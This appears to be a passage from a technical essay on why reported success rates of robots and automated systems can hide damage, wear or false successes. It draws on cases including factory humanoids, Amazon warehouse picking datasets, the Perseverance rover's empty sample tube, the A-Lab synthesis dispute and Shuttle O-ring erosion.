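Zhu and colleagues graded other apples soon after picking, and 91.2% of 297 robot-picked ones received the highest US grade. The orchards and varieties differed from those in the storage test, so comparing the two results would not show how much damage appeared during the month of storage. Measuring that would require inspecting the same apples before and after storage.

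The delay between picking and testing also has to be the same for every group. *CLASP (2026)* describes a blueberry-picking robot that succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. The researchers measured how firm the berries were, since bruising generally softens them. They tested the robot's berries about five hours after picking but the hand-picked ones immediately. Any difference in firmness could therefore come from the robot, the extra hours off the plant, or both.

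Some picking trials cannot measure bruising. *HarvestPoint-ACT (2026)* reports an 88% success rate on a model tree with artificial fruit, counting a success when the robot releases the chosen fruit into the bin. It gives no damage rate because, as the paper notes, artificial fruit cannot show bruising. Such a test can compare how well robots find and grasp fruit, but a policy that would crush every real fruit could still get a perfect score.

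### What physical tests cost

The apple results arrived a month after the harvest. At the robot's average pace, its two arms could make more than 7,000 attempts in eight hours without stopping, so a worn suction cup could bruise a lot of fruit before the first inspection revealed the damage. A factory can test a connector within seconds by pulling on it, but even that adds time to every cycle.

Testing can also wear or destroy the part. Each pull loads the latch again, and unplugging a connector to look at its pins rubs the contacts. Patel and colleagues pressed tomatoes to find the force that damages them, which left those tomatoes unfit for sale. When a test does such damage, the factory has to test a sample and apply the results to the untested parts.

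Small samples make that step less certain. To estimate a range that covers 90% of bolts with 95% confidence, NASA multiplies the standard deviation of the clamp loads by a factor that depends on the number of tests. For the 30 results described earlier, the factor is 2.145 and the range is ±50% of the average. With only six tests and the same average and spread, the factor would be 3.733 and the range ±87%. An engineer who tested six bolts would have to plan for some clamp loads as low as 13% of the average, even though the screwdriver had reached the right torque every time.

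## Records from working robots: success counts, damaged goods and wear

Robots in factories and warehouses repeat a task for months with real materials, far more times than in a laboratory trial, so their records can reveal rare damage and slow wear that a trial of 20 or 30 attempts would probably miss. But the records contain only what someone decided to measure, and companies choose which figures to publish.

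### Humanoid robots in three factories

In June 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT broadcast six days of work on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology, which makes devices for other brands. AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a success rate of 99.99% and a line output of 17,625. If AGIBOT rounded the rate to two decimals, between 4 and 9 tasks failed.

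AGIBOT did not define a task or a success. The totals average 3.7 tasks per tablet, so one tablet probably involved several tasks. Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* gives the same success rate for the tablets inspected, which would mean only one or two failures.

According to Yicai Global, the robots took tablets from a conveyor, put them into test equipment at the final inspection stations, and sorted the good ones from the defective. The robots apparently handled the tablets while the test equipment inspected them. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the robots could tell good products from bad with 100% success, and that they worked around the clock. Six full days would be 144 hours, but the 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. shifts reported by Yicai Global add up to 66 hours,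 which is much closer to AGIBOT's figure.

AGIBOT's statement about the run gives no figures for dropped or scratched tablets, later defects, human help or repairs. This omission is not evidence that any of these occurred. To find out, Longcheer would have to examine a sample of tablets after the robots put them down, because a robot handles each tablet again after the test.

The company's other figures have the same limits. AGIBOT claimed a success rate of over 99.9% in April, and LeiTech reports a July claim of 99.99% over 105 days. Press reports such as Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* attribute the June figures to the company, so they do not add an independent count.

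Xiaomi's figures also come from the company. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's robot at a station for self-tapping nuts rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, one percentage point below the "qualification rate" of human workers. The robot takes nuts from a feeder and places them in a fixture, and the station then tightens them (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The success rate could therefore measure only whether the robot placed the nut correctly, and not whether the finished joint was sound.

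The 90.2% and 98% success rates may not measure the same thing. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*, the 90.2% was for installing nuts on both sides of the station at once, during a three-hour run with a required cycle time of 76 seconds. At that pace, the robot would have run about 142 cycles and failed about 14. If the two sides failed independently, each succeeded about 95% of the time. If the later 98% counts single nuts, the real improvement would then be from about 95% to 98%. Xiaomi did not publish the cycle time, number of parts or level of autonomy with the new figure, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*.

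If the 98% counts whole cycles at the old pace, the robot fails about once an hour. How much that matters depends on whether someone can replace the nut or has to stop the line.

The American company Figure tested its Figure 02 humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for other robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, and BMW Group gives the same number of cars. These totals don't measure how well the robots did the work.

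Figure defined success as loading all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift, without anyone having to pause or reset the robot. Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not publish how well the robots met these targets. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, so even robots that just met the 99% target would have misloaded parts in about 300 cycles. The totals also imply 150 seconds of runtime per cycle, compared with a required 84, but the runtime may include waiting for the line.

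Unlike the other two companies, Figure described a hardware problem. The forearm failed more often than any other part. In the next model, the company removed the forearm circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, along with its moving cables. Figure called the failures "minimal" without giving a number, so outsiders can't calculate how many hours a forearm lasted or how long repairs took.

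| | AGIBOT, tablets | Xiaomi, nuts | Figure, sheet metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | The company | The company, through the press | The company; BMW also gives the number of cars |
| Amount of work | 64,828 tasks | Not given with the 98% | Over 90,000 parts |
| Success rate | 99.99% | 98% | Target only: over 99% of cycles per shift |
| Later defects or damaged work | No figures | No figures | No figures |
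| Repairs or robot failures | No figures | No figures | Forearm failures, without a count |

### How Amazon labels defects caused by a robot

Amazon's researchers have published much more detail about what goes wrong when robots handle goods. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings of more than 235,000 picks in an Amazon warehouse. In each pick, a robot arm with a suction gripper lifted an object from a crowded container and placed it on a tray. A pick counted as successful if the robot moved exactly one object without opening or breaking its packaging.

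The dataset covers a few kinds of defect. In a "multi-pick", the robot transfers several objects at once. This is a false success if the completion signal only registers that something reached the tray. A "package defect" means that the packaging opened or the object came apart, which is a damaging success if the right object still arrived. An item that broke inside an intact box would not fit any of these categories.

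A technician who operated the system labelled each pick, and expert annotators then checked the labels. An image was marked as defective only if the annotators could see the defect in it, so a box that had opened on the far side counted as normal in a picture of its near side. The annotators also marked the first video frame in which a defect became visible, so that researchers could develop methods that stop the robot in time.

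Mitash and colleagues trained one program to find defects in single images and another to find package defects in videos, and published the error rates.

| Defect | Evidence | Defective examples in the dataset | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects picked | One image | 7,813 | 66% | 5% |
| Package opened or came apart | One image | 11,490 | 27% | 5% |
| Package opened | Video | 2,951 | 31% | 23% |
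| Object came apart | Video | 2,165 | 21% | 3% |

The video categories overlap, since their counts add up to more than the 4,070 defective videos. These numbers don't measure how often the robot caused defects, because the researchers collected defective examples specifically for the dataset.

Mitash and colleagues say that a warehouse typically needs a miss rate below 5% and a false rejection rate below 1%. Suppose 1% of 100,000 picks damage the packaging. The program that used single images would catch 730 of the 1,000 damaged packages but would also reject 4,950 good ones. A program that just met the requirement would catch 950 and reject 990 good ones, so about half of the packages it rejected would be undamaged.

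The high miss rate for multi-picks may be partly due to using a single view, in which one object can hide another. A scale could catch many of these errors, because the warehouse has a recorded weight for each product. It would also be a more independent check than another camera.

### Later attempts to detect damaged goods

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to revise its verdict and written explanation over several rounds. It was right on 72.5% of the ARMBench test and 73.3% of recordings from Sparrow, an Amazon picking robot, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude 3.7, now an old model, scored 65% on both after seeing three examples. The trained model scored 91.7% and 99.0% on two sets of simulated tasks. Researchers had deliberately caused the simulated failures in a limited number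 of ways, such as leaving the gripper open, while the warehouse failures were more varied.

Many of the training labels from the warehouse came from the robot system's own logs, so false successes in those logs could carry over to the model.

Damage is also hard to see when the product is unfamiliar. *Kaputt* (2025) presents images of retail goods from Amazon's warehouses (more than 230,000, according to Voxel51's *Defect Detection Gets Real*). None of the anomaly detectors tested on them scored above 56.96% AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen damaged item as more likely to be damaged than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Guessing scores 50%. Voxel51 notes that the best methods reach 99.9% on an older test with controlled photographs. In a warehouse, most products appear only a few times and in any position, and a harmless crease can look much like a dent.

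Amazon describes a way to detect damage by comparing an image of an item with an earlier image of the same product, which gives the model an idea of what the product should look like. The earlier image may show a different unit, so the comparison cannot show when the damage happened. Attributing damage to a robot requires checking the same item before the robot touches it.

The type of failure matters as much as the number of failures. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that a missed pick does little harm if the item stays undamaged in its container, because the robot can try again. A damaged item needs replacing, and picking several items together (a multi-pick) causes errors further along the line. In a trial of about 17,000 picks, the researchers estimated that a new way of choosing grasps could reduce wrong picks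 by 38% and dropped items by 41%, but multi-picks by only 2%. These differences would not be visible in a single success rate.

### A hundred thousand attempts to fill shelves

Another Amazon project kept a nearly complete record of what a robot did to the goods. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves. A person checked each item for existing damage before the robot received it, and human annotators classified the outcomes of the robot's most recent 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

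| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly, nothing dropped or damaged | 85,859 |
| Item not stored but still held safely | 9,311 |
| An item fell to the floor | 3,767 |
| An item was damaged | 244 |
| Another problem, such as an item sticking out of the shelf | 819 |

The 85.9% success rate measures safe completion, because Hudson and colleagues don't count an attempt as successful if it causes damage, including damage to items already on the shelf. The "other" category includes conditions that might cause trouble later, such as an item that sticks out and could catch on something when a mobile robot moves the shelf.

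The warehouse's tracking system can automatically label falls and failed insertions. Without the annotators, most of the 1,063 attempts in the last two rows could have passed as successes. They make up about 1% of the apparent successes but include most of the damage.

A damage rate of 0.24% also shows why long records are useful. At that rate, 30 attempts would have a 93% chance of causing no damage, while 20 hours of work at the robot's average pace would damage about a dozen items. With 244 cases, the annotators could identify causes. More than a quarter of the damage came from falls, 14% from pushing books in so that their pages or covers caught, and 10% from crushing light boxes in the gripper.

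The operators knowingly accept some of this risk. Elastic bands across the front of each shelf keep the items in, and a separate mechanism pulls them aside. In 4.8% of attempts, the mechanism did not fully clear the opening. The robot continues because 60% of those attempts still succeed and trying takes only a few more seconds. But the bands caused 19% of the falls, sometimes by flinging the item back out. Hudson and colleagues say the policy of continuing has to change as Amazon uses more of these robots, and they are developing a program to decide when the robot should stop.

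### Measuring the accuracy a robot has lost

None of these figures measures gradual wear in the robot itself. Like the worn fixture described earlier, a worn robot can lose accuracy for a long time before any task fails.

Engineers can find this loss by having the robot repeat a fixed set of movements at regular intervals, with the same load and speed, while an external instrument measures where the tool goes. They compare each set of measurements with one they took when the robot was in good condition.

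The instrument has to be external because the robot calculates its position, like the 8 mm depth reading, from its joint angles. If a link bends, or a gear wears between the angle sensor and the arm, the calculated position can still match the target while the tool misses it.

Qiao, Schlenoff and Weiss (2017), in *Quick Positional Health Assessment for Industrial Robot Prognostics and Health Management*, developed a test of this kind at NIST. Their instrument records the time, the tool's position in three dimensions and its tilt around three axes. Qiao and Weiss (2018), in *Quick health assessment for industrial robot health degradation*, added a special target to make the measurement faster. Speed matters in a factory because the robot does no work during the test.

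An external measurement shows how far the tool is from where it should be, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. Qiao and Weiss therefore combined it with data from the robot's components. NIST has published such data for a UR5, a small industrial arm, including joint readings taken 125 times a second. The tests varied the payload, speed and temperature, since each can shift the tool even if nothing has worn out.

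Temperature alone can produce a large error, which an engineer could easily mistake for wear if the robot was cold in one test and warm in another months later. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026) cites a temperature-related error of 0.441 mm at the tool of a standard ABB robot, and an error of 0.0006 degrees in a single joint for each 1 °C of warming. One metre from that joint, warming by 10 °C would move the tool by about 0.1 mm, as much as the connector's whole tolerance. The UR5 in NIST's tests warmed from 25 to 35 °C in two hours, according to *Pose Compensation Method for Robotic Manipulators Based on Transformer*.

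A robot's positioning may drift even after a thorough warm-up. In *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (2026), the researchers ran a robot for about five hours until its temperature had settled, then measured the same positions repeatedly for about 14 hours overnight. The measured positions still drifted, following the temperature of the room.

A test also cannot detect a loss smaller than its own variation. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) describes a standard positioning test run three times on each of two robots. A UR10e arm had an average displacement of 0.017 mm every time. A Unitree G1 humanoid's results varied substantially between runs, so its owner would need many repetitions to distinguish early wear from ordinary variation.

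### Corrections that hide a growing error

A robot that corrects its own movements can hide wear, much as the lasers described earlier kept their light constant by drawing more current. *Linear motion (R-FLEX) for minature 6.2 mm pitch optical fiber position robots* (2026) tested a mechanism for tiny robots that position optical fibres. The mechanism makes a first move, an optical instrument measures the result, and a second move corrects the remaining error. The researchers measured the error after each move, using an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

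| Accuracy | Required of the whole robot | Measured for this mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 50 micrometres or better | Under 6 micrometres |
| After correction | 5 micrometres or better | Under 4 micrometres |

The error of the first move could grow eightfold and still meet the requirement, although errors from other parts of the robot will take up some of that margin. If the correction kept working, only a record of first moves would reveal the wear. The researchers plotted the mechanism's deviation from its calibration against its total use, with one point per test, and a graph of this kind would show such a trend.

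The same approach would work for the connector. If the arm uses a camera to correct its aim before each insertion, the factory could record the size of each correction. Corrections that grow over several months would be a warning even if every connector was seated properly.

### Looking for wear during ordinary work

Stopping thousands of robots for test motions is expensive, so factories also look for signs of wear in the data from ordinary work. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, the 2026 study of Renault's robots, followed 21 robots from a fleet of about 5,000 for up to three years. Five had confirmed mechanical failures, and the other 16 had no documented mechanical problems.

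The researchers used the difference between the controller's expected torque and the measured torque at each joint. They treated each set of three consecutive readings as the coordinates of a point in space and divided that space into small cells. The cells that contained a joint's points while the robot was healthy became its normal pattern. The health indicator is the share of the latest 5,000 points that fall outside those cells. At five readings per second, 5,000 points cover about 17 minutes of work.

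A robot that alternates between waiting, moving quickly and holding a heavy part produces sudden jumps in torque, which many other methods wrongly flag as faults or smooth away. This method treats the jumps as part of the normal pattern. It outperformed several deep-learning models on the Renault data. Each joint has its own indicator, so maintenance staff can see which joint triggered an alarm.

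All of this evidence comes from the robot's own controller, so it is less independent than an external position measurement. A new task or a heavier part could move readings into new cells without any wear, and staff would then have to relearn the normal pattern. The 21 robots are too few to estimate the failure rate of the whole fleet.

### The wheels of the Curiosity rover

Engineers have tracked completed work and damage separately for much longer on NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. Each of its six aluminium wheels has a thin skin and 19 raised treads. In 2013, the engineers noticed that sharp rocks were making holes in the skin faster than they had expected. The rover was still completing its drives, so the distance it covered did not reveal the damage. The engineers began to inspect the wheels regularly with a camera on the rover's arm.

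In March 2017, when the rover had driven 16 km, NASA reported that photographs from Mars showed the first two broken treads, both on the left middle wheel. Tests of identical wheels on Earth had indicated that a wheel with three broken treads has used about 60% of its life. With those results, engineers could estimate from the photographs how much life a wheel had left.

The same wheel had five broken treads by June 2022, and the team returned to photographing the wheels every 500 metres instead of every 1,000. Curiosity has driven more than 30 km on its original wheels. Nobody can replace them, so the engineers used what they learned to choose gentler routes and to change the software that controls each wheel's speed so that rocks exert less force on the wheels.

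## Case reports in which a later check overturned or changed a reported success

In August 2021, six months after landing, the Mars rover Perseverance carried out every step of its first rock sampling as planned, but the sample tube was empty.

### Perseverance's first rock core

The Perseverance rover collects rock samples for a later mission to bring to Earth. Its drill has a hollow bit with a sample tube inside. The bit cuts a ring into the rock, and the column left in the middle should end up in the tube. The rover then moves the tube into its body, checks the contents, seals the tube and stores it. On the first attempt, it did all of this without waiting for instructions from Earth.

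The team sent the commands on 5 August 2021. According to NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, the first data arrived at 2 a.m. California time the next day and showed that the drill had reached its full depth of 7 cm, and a photograph showed the hole with a pile of cuttings around it. About six hours later, more data confirmed that the rover had transferred, sealed and stored the tube.

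The volume measurement, which the rover takes by pushing a probe into the tube, arrived next. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission, reported that the probe had not met the resistance a rock core would give. A photograph also showed an empty tube. A faulty probe could not have made the tube look empty on camera, so the two checks together left little doubt that the core was missing.

The drill data could not have shown whether the rock core was intact, because a hollow bit cuts the same ring to the same 7 cm depth whether the rock in the middle stays whole or crumbles to powder. The depth reading in the connector task has the same weakness.

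The engineers might have noticed a problem in other drill readings, because crumbly rock can resist a drill differently from solid rock. They compared the readings with those from their successful tests on Earth, which had produced more than 100 cores, and found nothing unusual. But this was reassuring only if a failed core would have produced different readings, and the team had seen few failures of this kind. Ken Farley, the project scientist, told Scientific American (*Crumbly Mars Rock, Not Hardware Flaws, Scuttled Perseverance’s First Sample Attempt*, 2021) that cores had occasionally turned to powder and fallen back into the hole, but only in weak sedimentary rock.

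The Martian rock had looked hard and igneous. It had a flat face, and the tool that ground away a patch of its surface met enough resistance to suggest that the rock was fairly rigid. In hindsight, rusty stains and flakes around it suggested that water had weakened it long ago. The team searched the ground for a dropped core and found none. Photographs showed some material at the bottom of the hole, and the engineers concluded that the core had broken into powder and small fragments. They could not tell how much of it was in the hole and how much was in the pile of cuttings.

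The rover had sealed the tube before anyone on Earth knew about the problem. It presumably measured the volume before sealing, because the probe needs an open tube, but its programmed sequence continued regardless of the result. The attempt used one of the mission's 43 tubes without collecting any rock, although the team kept the tube as a sample of the Martian atmosphere, as JPL's *Meet the Mars Samples* explains.

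For the next attempt, on 1 September, the team added a pause before sealing so that the rover could photograph the open end of the tube with a camera on its mast. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Successfully Cores Its First Rock* (2021) reports that the first pictures showed the end of a rock core. The rover then vibrated the bit and tube five times, for one second each, to clear loose material from the rim. This can also make the core slide further in, and the inside of the tube was too dark to see in the pictures taken afterwards.

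The team was confident that the core was still there but did not let the rover continue, and instead ordered more pictures, some with the Sun at a better angle and others after sunset. If those were also unclear, the team could still use the volume probe. The second attempt produced a core, and SciTechDaily's *Testing Terrestrial Rocks to Help NASA’s Perseverance Rover Work on Mars* describes a new series of tests on Earth to find out why the first rock had crumbled.

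The rover already had a suitable check on its first attempt, but the team looked at the evidence before an irreversible step only on the second.

### What the A-Lab reported

Perseverance's probe produced a clear result within hours, but experts argued for two years about what the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that calculations predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then ground the product and put it into an X-ray machine.

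The lab used the X-ray pattern to decide whether it had made the target compound. X-rays scatter strongly from a crystal only at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each crystal structure gives a characteristic set of peaks. One program proposed which compounds were in the powder. Another then adjusted a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible, a method called Rietveld refinement. If the result indicated that the target made up more than half of the product, the lab recorded a success and stopped working on that compound.

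The refinement program was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. However, a model of the wrong compound can also produce a small mismatch. People analysed some of the patterns manually when the automatic fit was poor.

### The dispute over what the robots had made

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 compounds, including two that people had helped to make. In the A-Lab's data, 36 of these counted as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

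| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the metal atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in a standard database | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the order of atoms. Magnesium and nickel atoms, for example, are similar enough to take each other's places in a crystal. If the crystal is ordered, each metal has its own positions, but if it is disordered, the two are mixed at random over the same positions. The databases that supplied the targets contain only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate, but real crystals are often disordered.

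One of the reported successes was an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel. An X-ray peak near 18.4 degrees should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the magnesium and nickel were ordered as predicted, but only 33% as high if they were disordered. The peak in the A-Lab's model was much higher than the measured one, which suggests that the predicted order was absent. Chemists had already described the disordered compound in 1995.

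For other compounds, the ordered and disordered forms have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so the data cannot show which form the robots made. One of these compounds, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, is closely related to the ancient pigment Naples yellow. In such cases, Leeman and colleagues preferred the known compound as the simpler explanation. They accepted that the robots had made three of the predicted compounds, all of which other chemists had already reported. That would be a success rate of 5%.

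Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had answered earlier criticism in December 2023 by posting additional data in support of the results. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, called the approach very interesting, but said a knowledgeable person was still needed to work out what the robots had made.

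### The 2026 correction

In January 2026 the journal published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could also explain their patterns. The total had fallen from 41 to 40 because the A-Lab's training data had mistakenly included one of the compounds.

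The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) no longer has the word "novel" in its title and reports a success rate of 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. A one-line summary beneath the corrected abstract still credits the lab with 41 novel compounds.

The critics' count of three successful compounds and the authors' count of 36 are not directly comparable, because the two groups defined success differently. In the corrected paper, a compound is a success if it is either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel could therefore be a success by this rule and a failure by the critics' rule, even if both groups agreed on where its atoms were.

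The two groups also assessed purity differently. Szymanski and colleagues found that, in each of the 36 cases, only a model that included the target fitted the pattern satisfactorily. This is evidence that the target was present, but they add that many samples contained prominent by-products. The A-Lab had counted one barium compound as a success, but Leeman and colleagues estimated that a disordered version of it made up only 21% of the sample, below the A-Lab's own threshold of one half.

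An X-ray pattern cannot show whether a compound is new. The original paper stated that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. According to the correction, "novel" was intended to mean new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. A table in the corrected paper's supplement lists 42 targets that it does not class as failed syntheses. For 38 of them, Szymanski and colleagues found a report of the same or a closely related compound, although one of these reports appeared after they submitted the original paper.

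| | Original paper, 2023 | Critique, 2024 | Correction, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds made | 41 of 58 | 3 of 58 | 36 of 57, with 4 more inconclusive |
| Is a disordered version a success? | In some cases | No | Yes |
| Claim about novelty | 52 of 58 targets had no known earlier synthesis | None of the products was new | New to the A-Lab's system, not necessarily to science |
| Evidence for identity | Mostly automatic analysis of X-ray patterns | Manual analysis of patterns copied from published graphs | Manual analysis of the original patterns |

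Neither re-analysis was fully independent of the completion signal. Leeman and colleagues worked separately from the A-Lab team and tested whether known compounds could explain the measurements instead. But they had to reconstruct those measurements from published graphs, which gave them poorer data, and they did not claim their fits were definitive. The A-Lab team had the original data but was judging its own work, though outside reviewers later examined the new analysis.

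Both groups also relied on the same X-ray measurements. Manual analysis can correct a program's mistakes, but it cannot recover information missing from the measurements. Resolving the four inconclusive cases would require measuring another property of the powders, such as their chemical composition. Szymanski and colleagues recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories of this kind.

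The errors could also have affected which recipes the A-Lab tried next, because it used its readings to choose them. If it wrongly counted a recipe as a success, it stopped searching for a better one. The original paper reported that 37% of the recipes had produced their targets, and the corrected version gives 30%.

### O-ring erosion on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle case did not involve a robot, and the later check was more direct than in either of the others. After each launch, ships recovered the two solid-fuel boosters from the ocean, and engineers took them apart and inspected the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between booster sections. On several flights from which the Shuttle returned safely, hot gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it.

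NASA continued to fly the Shuttle. On 28 January 1986, a joint in the right booster of *Challenger* leaked burning gas, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, analysed the earlier reasoning in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

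On a space shuttle flight in January 1985, erosion went a third of the way to the centre of an O-ring. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when they cut it all the way to the centre, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman objected that this was not what engineers mean by a safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The boosters' designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so Feynman called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong."

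The ratio of three would have been useful only if the next erosion was sure to be about as deep as the last. Engineers had a formula for predicting the depth, but Feynman pointed out that some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice what it predicted. From that scatter alone, erosion predicted to reach one third of the radius could reach two thirds. The size of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint.

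Gas had already caused deeper erosion in April 1985, when it removed 4.3 mm of a ring in a booster's nozzle joint, more than the ring's radius of about 3.6 mm. A second ring held, and the Shuttle landed safely. NASA then formally restricted launches but waived the restriction for each later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

### How a safe flight can be bad news

A safe return is some evidence that a vehicle is safe, so the officials could reasonably give the record some weight. But they were wrong to ignore what the inspections had added.

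Suppose a joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint fails on 1% of flights and a flawed one on 20%, so the average risk is 10.5%. Erosion appears after 5% of safe flights with a sound joint and after 50% with a flawed one.

| What the engineers know after one flight | Chance that the joint is flawed | Risk on the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the flight has not happened yet | 50% | 10.5% |
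| The flight was safe | 45% | 9.5% |
| The flight was safe, and the ring had eroded | 89% | 18% |

Someone who knows only that the flight returned would lower their estimate of the risk, while someone who has seen the ring would nearly double it.

The number of safe flights was also too small to support the most optimistic claims. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A risk of 1 in 100 would produce that record 79% of the time, so the record could not show that the risk was lower. Even a 10% risk per flight would produce it about 8% of the time. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

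The evening before the accident, engineers had argued that cold weather made leaks more likely because cold rubber springs back more slowly to fill a gap. The launch temperature would be close to freezing. Participants in the debate looked at the temperatures of flights on which the rings had been damaged and saw no clear trend, since damage had occurred on warm days too.

The trend appears when the undamaged flights are included. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights, and on seven of them the rings between booster sections were damaged. Damage occurred on all four flights with a joint temperature of 17 °C or below and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage was about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because the temperature limit was chosen after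 seeing the results, but the pattern was strong enough to justify a delay.

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, but it continued to accept other kinds of damage when flights succeeded. Insulating foam had repeatedly broken off the Shuttle's external tank and hit the vehicle without causing a disaster. In 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam had made a hole in its wing during launch.

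### Experiments on near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but did not, partly because of luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat near-misses as warnings or successes.

In one experiment, people read about a manager of an uncrewed spacecraft who, under time pressure, skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either went well, failed because of the flaw, or ran into the flaw and survived because the spacecraft happened to be at a favourable angle to the Sun.

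People rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the failure. The near-miss and the failure revealed the same flaw and poor decisions, so the difference in ratings came from luck. A manager who gets good ratings after a near-miss has little reason to investigate it.

In another experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to choose between waiting and driving through bad weather, which could damage the rover. Those who learned that earlier drives in similar weather had ended safely chose to drive more often than those without this information. Near-misses seemed to make the danger feel smaller even when people knew the odds of damage.

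Of the two experiments, this one is closer to the situation of a factory manager whose robot keeps completing a task with worn parts. But the participants made decisions about imaginary equipment and had nothing of their own to lose. The results show a tendency in how people judge risk, which may be stronger or weaker in a factory.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin gave people descriptions of hurricanes that had spared their homes. People became less willing to protect themselves against the next storm when the description suggested only that the home had come through safely. This effect disappeared or reversed when the description included a sign of how close the harm had been, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car.

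*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) reports similar evidence from real organisations, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without clear signs of danger. The study was observational, so other differences between the incidents may explain part of the result.

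These follow-up studies share authors with the original, so they are not independent replications. In an older study of a related effect, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient survived. An independent team obtained the same result in 2023 with a much larger group. That supports the general idea that outcomes influence how people judge decisions, but it does not test the claim that near-misses lead people to take more risks.

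The hurricane and airline results suggest that the wording of robot inspection reports matters. Readers may count "Task completed, minor wear" as a success. Stating the remaining margin makes it easier to see how close the robot came to failing.

### What a case can establish

A single case can disprove a general assumption. The August 2021 case showed that a full-depth hole and a correctly sealed tube do not guarantee a rock sample. A case can also show how a failure happens in enough detail for engineers to look for the same mechanism elsewhere. They can see that a depth reading would miss rock crumbling inside a drill, even without knowing how often that happens.

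The number of published cases is almost no help in estimating how common such failures are. Ten reports of false successes could come from 100 tasks or from 100 million. People also write about surprising results more often than about checks that confirm a success, while false successes that nobody checks go unreported. These effects bias the count in opposite directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

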